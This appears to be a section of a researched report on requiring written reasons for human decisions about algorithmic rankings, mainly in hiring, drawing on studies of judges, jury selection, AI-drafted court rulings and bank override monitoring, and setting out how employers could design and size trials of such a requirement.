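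The experiments therefore give no fixed estimate of how much employers discriminate against women or in which direction. They still support the more limited claim that people can adjust the criteria to favour a candidate they already prefer, and this applies to many kinds of preference. In an experiment on college admissions, white participants who favoured Black applicants justified their choice with grades and other non-racial criteria just as much as those who favoured white applicants did.

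Professional training doesn't seem to stop people from writing reasons that leave out what influenced them. In 2019 experiments by Liu and Li, legally irrelevant facts influenced the rulings of serving Chinese judges, consistent with earlier studies. Liu and Li then examined how the judges justified the affected rulings. Some gave a legal standard or concept a convenient meaning, or adjusted whether a law applied. Others inferred or denied that the defendant had caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or drew different conclusions from the same facts. Interpreting law and weighing facts are ordinary parts of a judge's work, so a reader of the opinion would have trouble spotting the irrelevant influence. Liu and Li conclude that a well-argued opinion doesn't guarantee that the judge can be trusted.

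In American jury selection, lawyers can reject some prospective jurors without explanation, but since 1986 they have had to give a race-neutral reason, in writing or aloud, if the other side plausibly objects that a rejection was racial. Sommers and Norton tested how such reasons work by having students, law students and practising lawyers play a prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. Participants had to remove one of two prospective jurors, one familiar with police misconduct and the other sceptical about statistics, and the researchers varied which of the two was Black.

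Participants removed the first juror 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. They rarely mentioned race. *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges* reports that 96% gave the police misconduct or the scepticism about statistics as their most important reason. Both are good reasons for a prosecutor to worry about a juror, and many participants would have given the same one whatever the juror's race. For about a quarter of them, race seems to have determined which of the two reasons they gave.

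An organisation can teach its staff what reasons to write. *Whitewashing the Jury Box*, a report on jury selection in California, describes training manuals that taught prosecutors to hide race-based rejections of jurors, and how prosecutors relied on stock "race-neutral" reasons. Since 2022, California law has presumed certain common reasons invalid in criminal trials, such as a juror's distrust of the police, unless the lawyer can show that they had nothing to do with prejudice. An employer's lawyers could similarly circulate a list of safe reasons for rejecting a candidate whom the algorithm ranked 40th.

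### When a language model writes the reason

A person who invents a respectable reason at least has to search the file for one. A language model can now do this for them, using the CV, the score and the decision to write a fluent justification in seconds, and it can justify the opposite decision equally well.

Judges have gone furthest in using language models to write reasons for decisions they have already reached. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen, China, where the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They expect this sequence to last however good the models become, because judges will remain responsible for their rulings. They also suspect that the sequence strengthens errors and biases, since it gives the judge a well-written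 argument for what he or she already believes.

The university's HKU Bulletin (2025) reports that this research found language models may reinforce judicial bias. The research article claims less, describing the evidence from its experiment with real judges as mixed. Liu had earlier found that delegating the writing to another person reinforced bias, so the concern is reasonable, but it is still unconfirmed for language models.

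The practice is spreading. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that the city's judges averaged 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that dozens more Chinese cities would get the system. At about three cases per working day, judges have little time to revise a draft that already reads well. In Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly gave some of 1,559 trial judges access to an AI assistant, and those who were also trained on it were more likely to adopt it.

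In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. According to the AUSPUBLAW article, the orders misquoted state law, attributed invented quotations to defendants and referred to people who had no part in the cases. The judges later said that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, in the other. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because it relied on court cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had drafted the ruling, apparently with AI, and the trial judge had signed it.

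A British tax judge was more open in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025). He disclosed that he had used AI to summarise the documents, and said that he had checked the summaries and that the judgment was his own. Readers can hold him to these statements, although they cannot see how carefully he checked.

AI can also affect reasons that officials write themselves. The Home Office has developed a tool that summarises asylum seekers' interviews for the officials who decide their claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion, notes that 9% of the summaries in the pilot were inaccurate. Applicants do not see the summaries and, as far as the lawyers could establish, do not learn that AI is involved. An official could write a careful reason in her own words but base it on something the applicant never said. The applicant could point out the error but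 would have no way of finding out where it came from.

#### Reasons without a reasoner

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, raises an objection in the AUSPUBLAW article that he considers more important than such errors. Holding officials accountable means making them give an account of what they did and why, and he argues that a text nobody thought through is not an account. He accepts that some decisions are too simple to need one. If a camera films a driver going through a red light, for example, a computer-written description is enough, but he thinks few administrative decisions are that simple.

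Officials and judges have always had clerks to draft for them, but Pasquale argues that a clerk reasons about the facts and has some experience of the world they come from, while a model only predicts words. He also argues that officials must know the case themselves, whatever a model can do. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, the law required a minister to consider submissions about a site that Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to understand the submissions himself and form his own view of them. "A mere summary of them cannot suffice", one of them wrote. By that standard, even an excellent AI draft would fail if the official had signed it without knowing the case.

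The standard is hard to apply. Pasquale concedes that a minister with more than 700 pages of submissions cannot read them all, and that it may be very difficult to find out afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or had a machine answer them. He cites another law professor, Adam Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping as a way to get decent decisions without using too many resources. Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubts auditors could define rubber-stamping, let alone prove it. The officials who could set up such audits are often not the people asking for them.

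If an employer requires written reasons to make recruiters think, letting AI draft them defeats the purpose. Even the students who scribbled vague approval had to spend a moment on each suggestion. A draft also spares recruiters the discomfort of writing a bad reason themselves. If the employer wants feedback on the ranking software, an AI draft is of very little use, because a draft based only on the software's data won't mention that the recruiter recognised an unusual job title.

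A later reviewer loses less, as long as the text is accurate and the employer adopts it as its reason. But the reviewer has to be able to correct mistakes. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits, a court would have little power to overturn a referee's findings of fact, because it cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Experts quoted in press coverage warned that a claimant could therefore be stuck with an AI system's mistake because a hurried referee had signed it.

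### Why keep an insincere reason?

The record can still be useful, because a reason commits the organisation to a claim that others can check, whether or not its author believed it. Other people discovered the invented quotations in the American orders by comparing the text with the case. They could not have made that comparison if the judges had issued the same orders without reasons.

Having to find a respectable reason also limits what people can do. Research on discrimination suggests that people who want to avoid looking biased tend to discriminate mainly where another explanation is available. The students in the construction experiment could favour the man because he was always ahead on something. A recruiter whose favourite has less education, less experience and a lower score has no such explanation, and will have to drop him, lie about a fact or write a visibly weak reason. So the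 requirement should restrain bias more when one candidate is clearly stronger than when candidates are close, as they usually are for the last few places on a shortlist.

Written reasons would be stronger evidence if people had to name their criteria first, as in Uhlmann and Cohen's last experiment. The 2020 replication repeated other parts of their research but not that experiment. An experiment on a different subject does offer support. People judged research on whether day care is worse for children than care at home, and those who first said which research method they trusted more did not go on to mark down studies for contradicting their beliefs. A criterion recorded before anyone has seen the candidates gives a reviewer something to compare the later reason with.

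### One record or thousands

A reviewer with one record and the applicant's file can check whether the reason concerns this applicant, whether its facts are true and whether it addresses the strongest evidence on the other side. If the recruiter wrote that number 40 had run a warehouse and that is false, the reason fails, whatever the recruiter really thought. The reviewer can later check whether the recruiter took a promised step, such as calling a referee. If system logs show that the recruiter never opened the applicant's references, a note about them has little basis.

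The reviewer usually can't learn from one record whether the reason was the real one, or whether the recruiter applied it to everybody. That takes many records, and preferably ones that also cover the decisions to follow the ranking. Suppose a company's recruiters often have to choose between a more educated and a more experienced candidate, and that they cite education as often as the students did: in 50% of cases when the man has more of it and 22% when the woman does. The chance variation to expect in a gap between two such percentages is about

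√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records. With ten records of each kind this comes to about 20 percentage points, so a gap of 28 could easily be luck. With 100 of each it is 6.5 points, and luck is a poor explanation. A single recruiter may take years to produce that many comparable choices, so an employer will often detect a pattern in a department before it can detect one in a person.

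The US Supreme Court considered how a prosecutor had questioned prospective jurors in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the case of a man tried six times for the same murders. Across the trials, the prosecution rejected 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have rejected. At the sixth trial, it asked the five Black prospective jurors it rejected a total of 145 questions, and the 11 white jurors who served a total of 12. The prosecutor gave a reason for each rejection, and some of those reasons might have been accepted if the court had considered nothing else. The difference in questioning helps explain where the reasons came from, because someone who answers 29 questions is more likely to say something a lawyer can use than someone who answers one.

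In a company's records, unlike in an experiment, the educated women may have applied for different jobs from the educated men or had weaker references, so a gap of 28 points could have an innocent explanation. An employer can use a pattern in the reasons to decide which files to reopen, but the pattern alone can't establish that the recruiter treated any particular applicant unfairly.

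## How should a requirement be set up and tested?

An employer that wants written reasons has to decide what recruiters see first, what they must write, who reads the reasons, and how to tell whether decisions improve. Take the recruiter with 200 ranked applicants and ten interview slots, who invites numbers 1 to 9 and number 40. Suppose the employer requires a reason for every override and for a random tenth of decisions that follow the ranking.

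### A first view, before the ranking

The recruiter could record a view of some applications before seeing any of the software's scores. Experiments suggest that this protects the first view from a bad ranking but protects the final decision less.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people from Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. Participants also saw a rating of each defendant's probability of guilt, which they believed came from an AI system. In the third case, the rating contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who made their judgement before seeing the rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. In the two cases where the rating was right, people who saw it first did better, but this advantage disappeared in a larger experiment with 260 people,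 nine cases and clearer evidence.

The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating and had to confirm or change their answer. In the first experiment, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32 of 74. That is 43%, compared with 34% of those who had seen the rating from the start, and chance could explain the gap. Of the 42 who ended up wrong, only 10 adopted the AI's verdict. The other 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as wrong. In the larger experiment the two groups were almost level, with 31% and 30% getting all three misleading cases right.

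Specialists may hold on to their first view more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. The AI outperformed the radiologists, so those who saw its findings immediately did slightly better. Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time overall, but these radiologists had to examine every image anyway.

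The most favourable result comes from *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), an online experiment in which 130 people tried two well-known brain teasers. People who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49% of the answers right. Those who first had a chance to answer alone got 67% right, up from 38% on their first attempt. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and people who had tried the puzzles first asked it for help about twice as often. The experiment therefore shows that an early attempt can make people seek good advice, but it did not test whether they would reject bad advice. Participants also chose whether to consult ChatGPT, whereas a recruiter receives a ranking without asking for it.

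Kaya and Bogers's study of Danish recruiters provides weak evidence for the opposite order. Recruiters who saw the algorithm's candidates before searching for more produced the most gender-balanced lists.

Recording a recruiter's first view before showing the ranking also lets the employer see when the ranking changed the recruiter's mind, which is useful even if the first view doesn't improve the decision. If people see advice first and agree with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on image labelling, showed workers the AI's recommendation only after they had made an initial choice.

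Reading all 200 applications without scores would use up most of the time the software saves. As a compromise, the recruiter could read the 20 highest-ranked applications and ten drawn at random from the other 180, shuffled together without scores. The recruiter marks each one "invite", "reject" or "unsure", and only then sees the ranking. The drawback is that the recruiter can miss good applications. In this round, the draw includes number 40 but leaves out number 57, which is equally good.

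The employer can also use the random ten to check the ranking. If the recruiter would invite one of them, the best guess is that 18 of the 180 lower-ranked applicants deserve a closer look. But with only one round, the true number could plausibly be anywhere between one and 80, so the employer would need to combine many rounds before drawing conclusions.

### What the recruiter writes

The recruiter decides to invite number 40 instead of number 10. A poor record of that override might read:

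> Excellent candidate with strong relevant experience. A better fit than others on the list.

An adequate one might read:

> I am inviting no. 40 instead of no. 10. Criterion 2 is running a warehouse shift. No. 40 ran a warehouse with 30 staff for six years (CV, page 2). The job title was "site coordinator", which the software may not have recognised. No. 10 has one year as a deputy (CV, page 1), but holds the safety certificate we list as desirable, which no. 40 lacks. My first view was "invite" for no. 40 and "unsure" for no. 10. At interview, we need to check whether no. 40 planned the shifts.

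The poor record would fit any of the 200 applicants. The adequate one compares the two people competing for the slot, so it explains why one was invited and the other rejected. It names a criterion that the employer fixed before applications opened, which makes it harder for the recruiter to change the standard to suit a favourite. It also gives the source of each fact and the strongest point against the decision.

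The form should ask for the same things when the recruiter follows the ranking, so "Ranked 150th" is not enough. Writing "No warehouse or supervisory work, so criteria 1 and 2 are not met" takes a few seconds longer and requires the recruiter to open the application.

### Who reads it, and when

It matters who reads the written reasons, because recruiters will probably notice what the organisation wants to hear. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. They were no more inclined to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. If the manager who bought the software reads every override, recruiters may conclude that the company wants fewer of them. A colleague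 who hires for another department and has no stake in the software would be a better reader.

One person can't do all the checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking individual outputs as they appear, checking how the system performs over many cases, and checking compliance with laws and contracts. In the hiring round, the colleague would read the records before the invitations go out, an analyst would read several months of records together to look for repeated faults, and a compliance officer would check that both reviews are happening.

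The first reading needs to happen within a day or so, while there is still time to invite number 10. The EDPS warns that reviewing a sample of decisions after they take effect may come too late for the people concerned. The colleague should pay particular attention when the recruiter abandoned a first view after seeing the ranking, since those are the cases where a wrong score could have changed the decision. Agudo and colleagues suggest giving an independent person or committee the last word when the human and the AI disagree.

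The problems the analyst finds in the written reasons should be fixed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in US public benefits, give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that senior staff should correct the tool instead of leaving front-line workers to adjust each case. Software that keeps misreading a job title should be corrected in the same way.

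Recruiters also need feedback. Within a week, the colleague can tell them which facts were confirmed and which questions the record didn't answer. Months later, the employer can tell them how number 40 did at the interview and, if hired, in the job. It is best not to comment on how often a recruiter overrides the ranking, because that would reveal which answer the organisation prefers.

### What it costs

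Writing reasons for all 200 decisions would take ten hours at three minutes each. Under the employer's rule, the recruiter writes one record for the override and records for a tenth of the 198 decisions that followed the ranking, or about 20.

| Reasons required for | Records | Writing time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 200 | 10 hours |
| The override and a random tenth of the rest | 21 | 63 minutes |
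| The override only | 1 | 3 minutes |

The adequate record above would take longer than three minutes to write, perhaps ten, but a record of a rejection that follows the ranking often takes less. Reading 30 applications without scores adds 90 minutes at three minutes each, though the recruiter would have read some of them anyway. Checking the 21 records adds another 42 minutes if the colleague spends two minutes on each. The total is about three and a quarter hours per round, or roughly 160 hours a year for an employer with 50 rounds.

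Employers have to cut the recruiter's other work to free that time. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used income data to find supposed benefit overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. A recruiter who must fill as many vacancies as before will make up the three hours by writing less carefully. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend increasing staff and review time as caseloads grow, and being very cautious about adopting such systems without the people to oversee them.

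### Why override rates are not enough

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS points out that the officers may have had good reason to trust the tool, or they may have stopped using their own judgement.

A change in the override rate is still worth investigating. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise that if staff suddenly overrule the system less often, agencies should find out why.

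To measure judgement, the employer has to score decisions on right and wrong rankings separately, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does for AI advice about German market listings. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's initial decision matches the AI's advice, their final decision can't show whether they relied on it. If the recruiter's first views match the ranking for 24 of the 30 applications, only the other six can show whether the recruiter gives way to the ranking. Whether giving way was wise depends on whether the recruiter's first view or the ranking was right about those six applicants.

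### The missing outcomes

If the employer interviews ten of 200 applicants and hires three, it sees how the ten interview and how the three work, but it learns nothing comparable about the other 190. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone sees.

The success rate of overrides can make a requirement look better than it is. If recruiters use 20 of their 100 interview slots for overrides over ten rounds, and ten of those 20 interviewees prove suitable, the success rate is 50%. If they use only eight slots for overrides after the employer introduces written reasons, and six of those interviewees prove suitable, the rate rises to 75%.

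But the other 12 slots now go to higher-ranked applicants. If eight of them are suitable, the total across all 20 slots rises from ten to 14, and the rule has helped. If only three are suitable, the total falls to nine. An employer that looked only at overrides would report the same success in both cases.

#### Test cases with known errors

One way around the problem is to plant cases where the employer already knows the answer, as Kupfer and colleagues did in *Check the box!*. An employer could add a few invented applicants to each round, some with wrong scores and some with right ones. If all the planted scores were wrong, a recruiter who distrusted every score would appear to judge every case correctly. A few of the right scores should look surprising, so that recruiters are tempted to override them.

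Airport security already uses a similar method. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught the item. The EDPS recommends the idea as a way to keep people alert, and it also provides instant feedback, which real hiring decisions can't.

The employer should tell recruiters that test cases exist, but not which ones. The system must remove the test cases before they take a slot from a real person. Putting wrong scores on real applications would be riskier, because one missed correction could keep someone from getting an interview.

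Test cases are seriously limited because employers can plant only the errors they have thought of. A recruiter may become good at spotting unrecognised job titles and still miss a bias that nobody has noticed. Recruiters may also be able to tell which CVs are invented.

#### A second reader who sees neither the ranking nor the decision

Another remedy is to have a second recruiter judge some of the real applications independently. The EDPS describes a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess the same case without knowing each other's decision. The second recruiter should not see the score or the written reason either, since a persuasive reason could influence how they judge the applicant.

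The second opinion can also be wrong. Fogliato and colleagues relied on a majority of 10 to 13 radiologists per image to establish what their X-rays showed. Even these experts agreed only weakly on the images used, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. Close decisions between applicants are probably no easier. Having three people read the same 20 disputed applications would be better than having one person read 60, though even three may share a prejudice.

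The employer, rather than the recruiter, should also choose which cases get a second reader. In the X-ray study, radiologists who had recorded their own diagnosis first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recruiters who have written down a firm first view may also be less likely to want a second opinion when they disagree with the ranking.

#### Assigning the requirement at random

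The best way to find out whether written reasons help is to require them from a randomly chosen group of recruiters and not from the rest. The employer can then compare all the applicants each group invited to interview. If both groups have the same number of interview slots and similar applicants, the group whose interviewees turn out better has made better choices. The employer does not need to know how the rejected applicants would have done. The interviewers should not know an applicant's rank or which group the recruiter was in.

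This comparison works less well for decisions without a fixed number of places. A benefits office may make fewer mistaken approvals simply because it refuses more claims, including some from people who qualify. In such cases, the trial also needs to check refusals, for example by reviewing a random sample of them a second time.

Random assignment also helps separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of recording a first view. Comparing a group that does both with one that does neither won't show the employer which part worked, so the test needs four groups: one that only records a first view, one that only writes reasons, one that does both and one that does neither. The judges in Liu's study did as well after a pause as after writing, so recording a first view, which takes less effort, may be enough.

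It is better to randomly assign the requirement to recruiters than to individual applications. A recruiter who has to explain one decision may think differently about the next, even when the next needs no explanation, which would make the effect of the requirement harder to measure. Recruiters who share an office may also copy one another, in which case whole offices should be randomly assigned instead.

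### How banks learn which reasons are good

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A lender sets a cut-off for credit scores, but a loan officer may approve someone below it (a low-side override) or decline someone above it (a high-side override). The officer enters a reason code for each override. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit scoring that covered override monitoring.

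The bank later compares how each group of borrowers repaid. The natural comparison for a low-side override is a loan just above the cut-off, because that is the weakest loan the bank makes without an exception. The figures below are invented.

| Loans | Number | Defaulted within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Score just above the cut-off | 2,000 | 5% |
| Low-side override: "income has risen since the credit report" | 200 | 4% |
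| Low-side override: "long-standing customer" | 200 | 11% |

The bank has no reason to discourage the first kind of override, because those borrowers repaid about as well as the ones just above the cut-off. It should stop accepting "long-standing customer" as a reason, even if officers sincerely believe in it. A colleague reading the records one at a time would have found both reasons sensible. The bail judges who distrusted defendants from out of state could have learned from a table like this.

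The method can't directly assess high-side overrides because people whom the bank declined have no loan to repay, although lenders can sometimes learn from credit bureaus how they repaid other lenders. The results also cover only the customers whom officers selected, so they don't show that everyone whose income has risen is a good risk.

In the hiring round, number 40 is the low-side override and number 10 is the high-side override. An employer could compare people hired because of "relevant work under an unusual job title" with people hired from just inside the top ten. But no bureau will tell the employer how number 10 did elsewhere, and there are far fewer hires to compare. At three hires a round, collecting 200 would take 67 rounds, even if every hire were an override for the same reason. Large employers and software vendors with many clients could make this comparison, but a small firm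 could not.

### How many decisions a trial needs

A small trial can easily miss a real improvement. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (the *power* of the trial), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If p₁ is the share of wrong rankings that people follow without written reasons, p₂ is the share with them, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of decisions needed in each group is

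n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The trial needs about 67 decisions per group to detect a fall from 65% to 41%, the difference Tao and colleagues found among students. It needs about 1,470 per group to detect a fall from 65% to 60%. That effect is about a fifth as large, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect, so the trial needs about 22 times as many decisions.

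These must be decisions in which the ranking was wrong. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the employer would need about 670 decisions to get 67 of these, and would have to know which 67 they were. With test cases, the employer needs fewer decisions and already knows which rankings are wrong.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, and decisions by the same recruiter aren't. A trusting recruiter will follow many wrong rankings and a suspicious one will follow few, so a second decision by the same person adds less information than one by someone new. The *intra-reviewer correlation* measures this, from 0 if one person's decisions are no more alike than different people's to 1 if they are all the same. The number of decisions has to grow by a factor of

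1 + (decisions per reviewer − 1) × correlation

With 20 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

| Change to detect | Independent decisions per group | With 20 per reviewer | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings followed: 65% to 41% | 67 | 195 | 10 |
| Wrong rankings followed: 65% to 60% | 1,470 | 4,260 | about 214 |
| Right rankings followed: 81% to 78% | 2,840 | 8,240 | about 412 |

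The table includes the last row because, if only a tenth of the rankings are wrong, a fall this small in the share of right rankings followed would cancel the students' whole gain. Such a fall is far harder to detect than the gain, so a trial with ten recruiters in each group could find a large benefit and miss an equally large loss.

Spreading the test cases over more recruiters reduces the number of cases needed. With five wrong rankings per recruiter instead of 20, the factor drops to 1.4, and the trial in the first row needs 94 decisions from 19 recruiters per group. That is about half as many test cases but nearly twice as many recruiters. Groups of only ten are also risky because one or two unusually trusting people could change the result.

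Showing each recruiter twenty wrong rankings, at two per round, would take ten rounds. The delay lets the employer see whether the effect lasts once the novelty has worn off and recruiters have stock phrases ready for their written reasons.

Trials that rely on interview results instead of test cases also take a long time. Detecting a rise in the share of suitable interviewees from 50% to 60% requires about 390 interviewees in each group. At ten interviewees per round, that is 39 rounds per group, and allowing for recruiters' habits would add more. Few employers have that many rounds, so several would have to run the same trial and pool their results.

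### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

An employer that has paid for a new procedure will be tempted to find something in the results that justifies it. It can protect itself by writing down beforehand which results would lead it to keep, change or drop the requirement. The main measure should combine the benefit and the harm:

net gain = share of rankings that are wrong × fall in wrong rankings followed − share that are right × fall in right rankings followed

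If a tenth of the rankings are wrong and recruiters respond as the students did, the net gain is 2.4 correct decisions per 100, or about five per round of 200. If writing reasons for every decision in a round takes ten hours, that is about two hours of writing for each extra correct decision. Whether the gain justifies the time depends on the job, and the employer should decide this before seeing the results.

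The hiring round could use a plan like the following. The threshold of one decision per 100 is an example, and "plausible range" means the 95% confidence interval around the net gain.

| Result | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| Best estimate of at least one more correct decision per 100, plausible range excludes a loss, and the effect persists in the last rounds | Keep the requirement |
| Recruiters follow fewer wrong rankings but also fewer right ones, with little or no net gain | Change the question or the cases that need a reason, then test again |
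| Recording a first view works as well alone as with written reasons | Keep the first view and drop the writing |
| Plausible range excludes a gain of one per 100 | Drop the requirement |
| Plausible range includes both a useful gain and a loss | Continue the trial or pool results with other employers |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that written reasons have no effect, or that the trial was too small to tell. With ten recruiters per group, the second explanation is more likely unless the effect is as large as it was among the students.

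If the employer also wants the records for appeals or for improving the software, the plan needs a separate standard for those purposes, such as the share of records whose facts a colleague can confirm, or the number of software faults the records helped fix. Otherwise, if the requirement failed to improve decisions, the employer could still justify keeping it by citing a purpose that nobody had mentioned or measured.

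The answer can also change when the vendor updates the software. If an update halves the error rate, the benefit of catching errors halves too, but writing the reasons takes as long as before. The employer should then recalculate the net gain with the new error rate and run the test cases again, since recruiters may behave differently once they have learned to trust the ranking.
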